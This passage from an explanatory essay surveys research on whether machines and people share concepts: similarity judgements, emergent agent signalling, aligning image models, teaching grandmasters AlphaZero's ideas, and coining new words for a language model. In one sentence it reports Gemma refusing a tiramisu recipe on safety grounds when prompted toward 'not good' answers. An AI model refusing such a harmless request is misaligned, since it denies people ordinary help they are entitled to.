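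To test the prediction, they compared 491 image recognisers with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The models most aligned with people were the best at learning new categories from between 1 and 80 examples of each, and the least aligned models usually did better than those in the middle. The order was the same on photographs chosen because image recognisers tend to get them wrong. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models classified 60 per cent of these photographs correctly, the five least aligned 31 per cent, and the five closest to average alignment 10 per cent. The relation between alignment and learning from few examples was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures the people had judged.

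This U may not be the one the theory predicts. In the theory, the lowest point is at 50 per cent agreement, which unrelated geometries would reach by chance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead measured each model's distance from the average model, which may not be at 50 per cent. The learner was also the machine. The results suggest that a human-like geometry helps a model learn categories defined by people, whereas the radiologist needs to learn from the model.

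In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues had machines teach other machines and, in further experiments, people. They separated a teacher's accuracy from how closely its representations matched the student's, and found that students learned better when the match was closer. This is more direct evidence that shared geometry helps a receiver, although the tasks were artificial.

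An invented example shows how an accurate teacher can fail. The teacher knows the correct labels of six X-rays but is allowed to show the student only two, one with a drain and one with a monitor wire. The teacher and the student each arrange the X-rays along a line. The student then gives each remaining X-ray the label of whichever example seems closer.

| | Drain 1 | Drain 2 | Drain 3 | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 |
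|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Student's positions | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7 |

The teacher picks the most typical case of each kind, drain 2 and wire 2. A student with the teacher's geometry would label everything correctly. But this student places the two examples at 3 and 12, so wires 1 and 3 are both closer to drain 2 and get the wrong label. Drain 3 and wire 3 would have taught the student to label all six cases correctly. If the teacher had known the student's geometry, it could have chosen that pair without changing its own, so an accurate model of the listener can sometimes make up for not sharing the listener's geometry.

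### Agents that match each other and miss the object

Two systems can also match closely and communicate successfully while ignoring what a person would think the message is about. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed this in *How agents see things* (2018) with two neural networks that had to develop their own signals. The sender saw two pictures, one marked as the target, and sent a symbol. The receiver saw the same pictures without the mark and had to pick the target. Training rewarded both networks when the receiver picked correctly.

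The networks learned to play well, and RSA showed that their representations had become almost perfectly aligned with each other. But those representations did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the pictures, such as which ones were of the same kind. Networks trained on photographs could even play the game with random noise, which contains no objects. Their shared signals apparently encoded low-level differences between pictures.

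An observer who saw the sender use one symbol for several pictures of dogs might translate it as "dog" and be wrong about the next picture. The symbol didn't have to mean "dog", because the agents could win by using any difference between the two pictures. Successful communication between machines, even with a high similarity score, is therefore weak evidence that either machine shares a concept with us. Testing whether people understand the symbols would require a person to play as the receiver. These agents were small and had no human language, so the result doesn't show that today's language models behave the same way.

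### Training a model towards human judgements

If models don't organise objects as people do, developers can train them to. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Nature published in 2025, did this for several image models. They had noticed that models capture some similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but are less systematic about broad relations, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both animals. Collecting enough human judgements to correct this would be expensive, so they built an artificial judge:

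1. They took a large image model and fitted a linear map with a shift, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, so that similarities between the new vectors predicted people's odd-one-out choices in the collection by Hebart and colleagues. The fit also had to reproduce how uncertain people were, and a penalty discouraged changes that would disturb close neighbours.
2. They used this adjusted model, the teacher, to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters. They then drew trios with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
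3. For each trio, the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most similar.
4. They trained other image models, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Suppose the teacher's similarities are 3 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and truck, and 0 for wolf and truck. Raising *e* to each number and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, training reduces Σ*p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero only when the two agree. The student therefore learns both which choice to make and how clear that choice is.

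The researchers also collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels. Some trios mixed broadly different categories, some required fine distinctions within a category, and some tested the boundaries between categories. The table shows how often models chose the same odd one out as most people.

| Kind of trio | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
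| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were for broad categories. Before training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals. For broad trios, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

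After training, the models were also better at learning a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy on photographs that usually mislead image recognisers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

People in these experiments only judged similarity. Nobody tested whether they could better predict the retrained models' mistakes or better understand explanations of those mistakes. A model that groups lizards with animals seems likely to be easier to explain, but these experiments don't show that it is. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable, because human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may differ between individuals and cultures.

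### When the score becomes the target

For broad categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. The researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the others, and individuals often differ from the majority, so a model that always gives the most common answer can score higher than any person. Once a model agrees with the majority as often as a person does, raising its score further makes it more like a summary of many people and may not make it easier for any one of them to understand.

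This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks something useful tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure itself. For example, a school's exam results are a less reliable guide to what its pupils know if the teachers spend the year drilling past papers.

A network can score high on similarity to humans without relying on the features that matter to them. Davari and colleagues trained a network towards chosen CKA patterns while its accuracy stayed about the same. An X-ray network could likewise learn to arrange its images as a radiologist would and still flag them based on the drain. Learning rare or complex features also raises the score very little. In the earlier two-feature example, a network that knew only the easy feature could raise its score by at most 0.005 by learning the hard one, even if the hard feature was the one that mattered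 to the patient.

Training a system to raise its similarity score also makes the score weaker evidence of shared content. In the earlier calculation, states with the same content matched 90 per cent of the time and states with different contents matched 5 per cent of the time, so a match made shared content about 95 per cent likely. If training raises the 5 per cent to 80 per cent, a match makes shared content only 53 per cent likely (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)).

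Muttenthaler and colleagues' training improved one-shot learning and robustness even though the models were not trained for those tasks, which suggests that it did more than raise the similarity score. Developers who want models that people understand could similarly test how well people predict a model's behavior, keep that test out of the training, and check whether the results improve along with the similarity score.

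### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Training a machine towards human concepts can't help with a concept that people don't have. Chess is a convenient place to look for such concepts, because programs have been stronger than people for decades and a move is easier to check than a diagnosis. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. This left open whether its network also contained concepts that people don't have.

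In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were in AlphaZero but not in human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the program's latent space that explains why it chooses one plan over another.

AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the activations *z*⁺ along its preferred line of play with the activations *z*⁻ along a worse line, and looked for a vector *v* for which

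*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step,

keeping the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible so that it used few neurons. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas that the program had learned late.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. To pass, a concept had to improve the earlier version's results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

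To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's own games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave a closer fit, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The test is indirect, because grandmasters may be able to conceive of a plan that doesn't appear in recorded human games.

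One of the surviving concepts shows how hard such ideas are to name. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to attack along a diagonal and provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are worth six points to the queen's nine by the usual count. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Players know each idea separately, but Schut and colleagues found the combination new, and they warn that their description may not capture it fully.

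The researchers therefore taught the concepts without describing them. All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

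| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small if each concept counts as one observation, because results this varied imply at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

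A bigger limitation is that the study had no control group of similar grandmasters who spent equal time practicing with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The four players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, because they routinely look for such moves. The researchers also assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty. They call the study a proof of concept.

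Even so, the experiment is one of the few to test on new cases what the receiver learned, and it used no words and didn't first match anyone's geometry. Shared geometry may still have mattered. To learn from examples, a player has to see what several positions have in common, and the researchers chose world champions because they expected the new ideas to lie just beyond what such players already knew. The same positions would probably teach a beginner nothing. The filters also selected concepts that another network could learn quickly, so the results are weak evidence about the many concepts that were discarded.

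### New words for machine concepts

Even after a grandmaster has learned one of these ideas, there is no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such ideas. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar word can mislead. When researchers found a single unit whose activity followed the sentiment of a text, they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name to remind people that it may differ from the human concept of sentiment.

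Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen as machines surpass people, as it did in chess and Go, rather than close as models improve. They accept that a long description in existing words might do instead of a new word, but point out that conversation would be awkward without the word "house" and that words can be combined, as in "houseboat". A good word also leaves out enough detail to be reusable, unlike an exact account of a network's calculations.

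Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The word begins as an arbitrary vector, and training adjusts it using pairs of answers in which only one shows the desired property. Training changes none of the model's other weights, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

They tried three words on Gemma, a language model from Google. The first stood for keeping to a requested length. With ordinary instructions, Gemma never produced answers in the requested ranges, which went up to 1,000 words, but with the new word it often did. The second stood for variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses included the right number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69 per cent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

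These two words carry human concepts to the machine. The third was meant to work in the other direction and stand for whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on those it scored highest and lowest. When asked for "extremely good" answers in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote an effusive one in the first case and refused on safety grounds in the second.

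No people had to learn any of these words. A reader of the tiramisu answers might conclude that the third word means "enthusiastic" or "willing to answer", and both would fit, as with "gavagai". People can use the word to produce more examples, which is useful, but they still have to work out what the examples have in common.

In an October 2025 follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language. They then put each explanation into a prompt in place of the word to check whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed even though they contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that a person would consider unrelated but that change the model's behaviour in a similar way. An explanation can therefore work for the model but misinform a human reader,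 as can happen with decoders when training rewards them only for reconstruction. Testing explanations on the model can't reveal this problem, so researchers also need to test them on people.

### Asking what a word meant

People can understand each other without perfectly matched concepts partly because they can interrupt. Rane and colleagues stress that people adjust their concepts to one another during a conversation, as when someone thinking of a red apple switches easily on learning that the speaker meant a green one. They argue that AI systems need the same ability, and that a fixed match between representations would not be enough.

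Linguists call such corrections repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) studied informal conversations in 12 languages and found that listeners asked for repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. A listener can say "Huh?", ask about one part of the sentence ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean the tall one?"). People tend to choose the most specific form they can, which saves the speaker work and shows what the listener has already understood.

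If a common noun had ten equally likely variants of meaning, the low end of Marti and colleagues' estimate, a listener could identify the right one with about four yes-or-no questions, since each question can halve the possibilities. Thirty variants would take about five questions. If one answer in ten were wrong, the capacity formula above implies that the listener would need roughly twice as many. But people tend to overestimate how many others share their meaning, so a listener may not realize that there is anything to ask.

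Language models rarely make up for this by asking clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared people's conversations with AI assistants to their conversations with one another. The assistants were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures to establish a common understanding also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. Developers have since replaced those models, so current rates may differ. An earlier study by Shaikh and others found that training on people's preferences between answers reduced this kind of checking, perhaps because people who compare single answers tend to choose a complete answer over a clarifying question.

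When a machine's message describes its internal states, the person may have to start clearing up any misunderstanding. A radiologist who reads "drain" can ask a language model whether it means the tube itself or any thin bright line, but the reply may be no more accurate than the first message. With the X-ray network, she can have someone erase the tube from the image, or replace it with a monitor wire, and see whether the flag disappears. If the flag stays when a wire replaces the tube, she knows that "drain" was too narrow a word and hasn't had to trust another description to find out.
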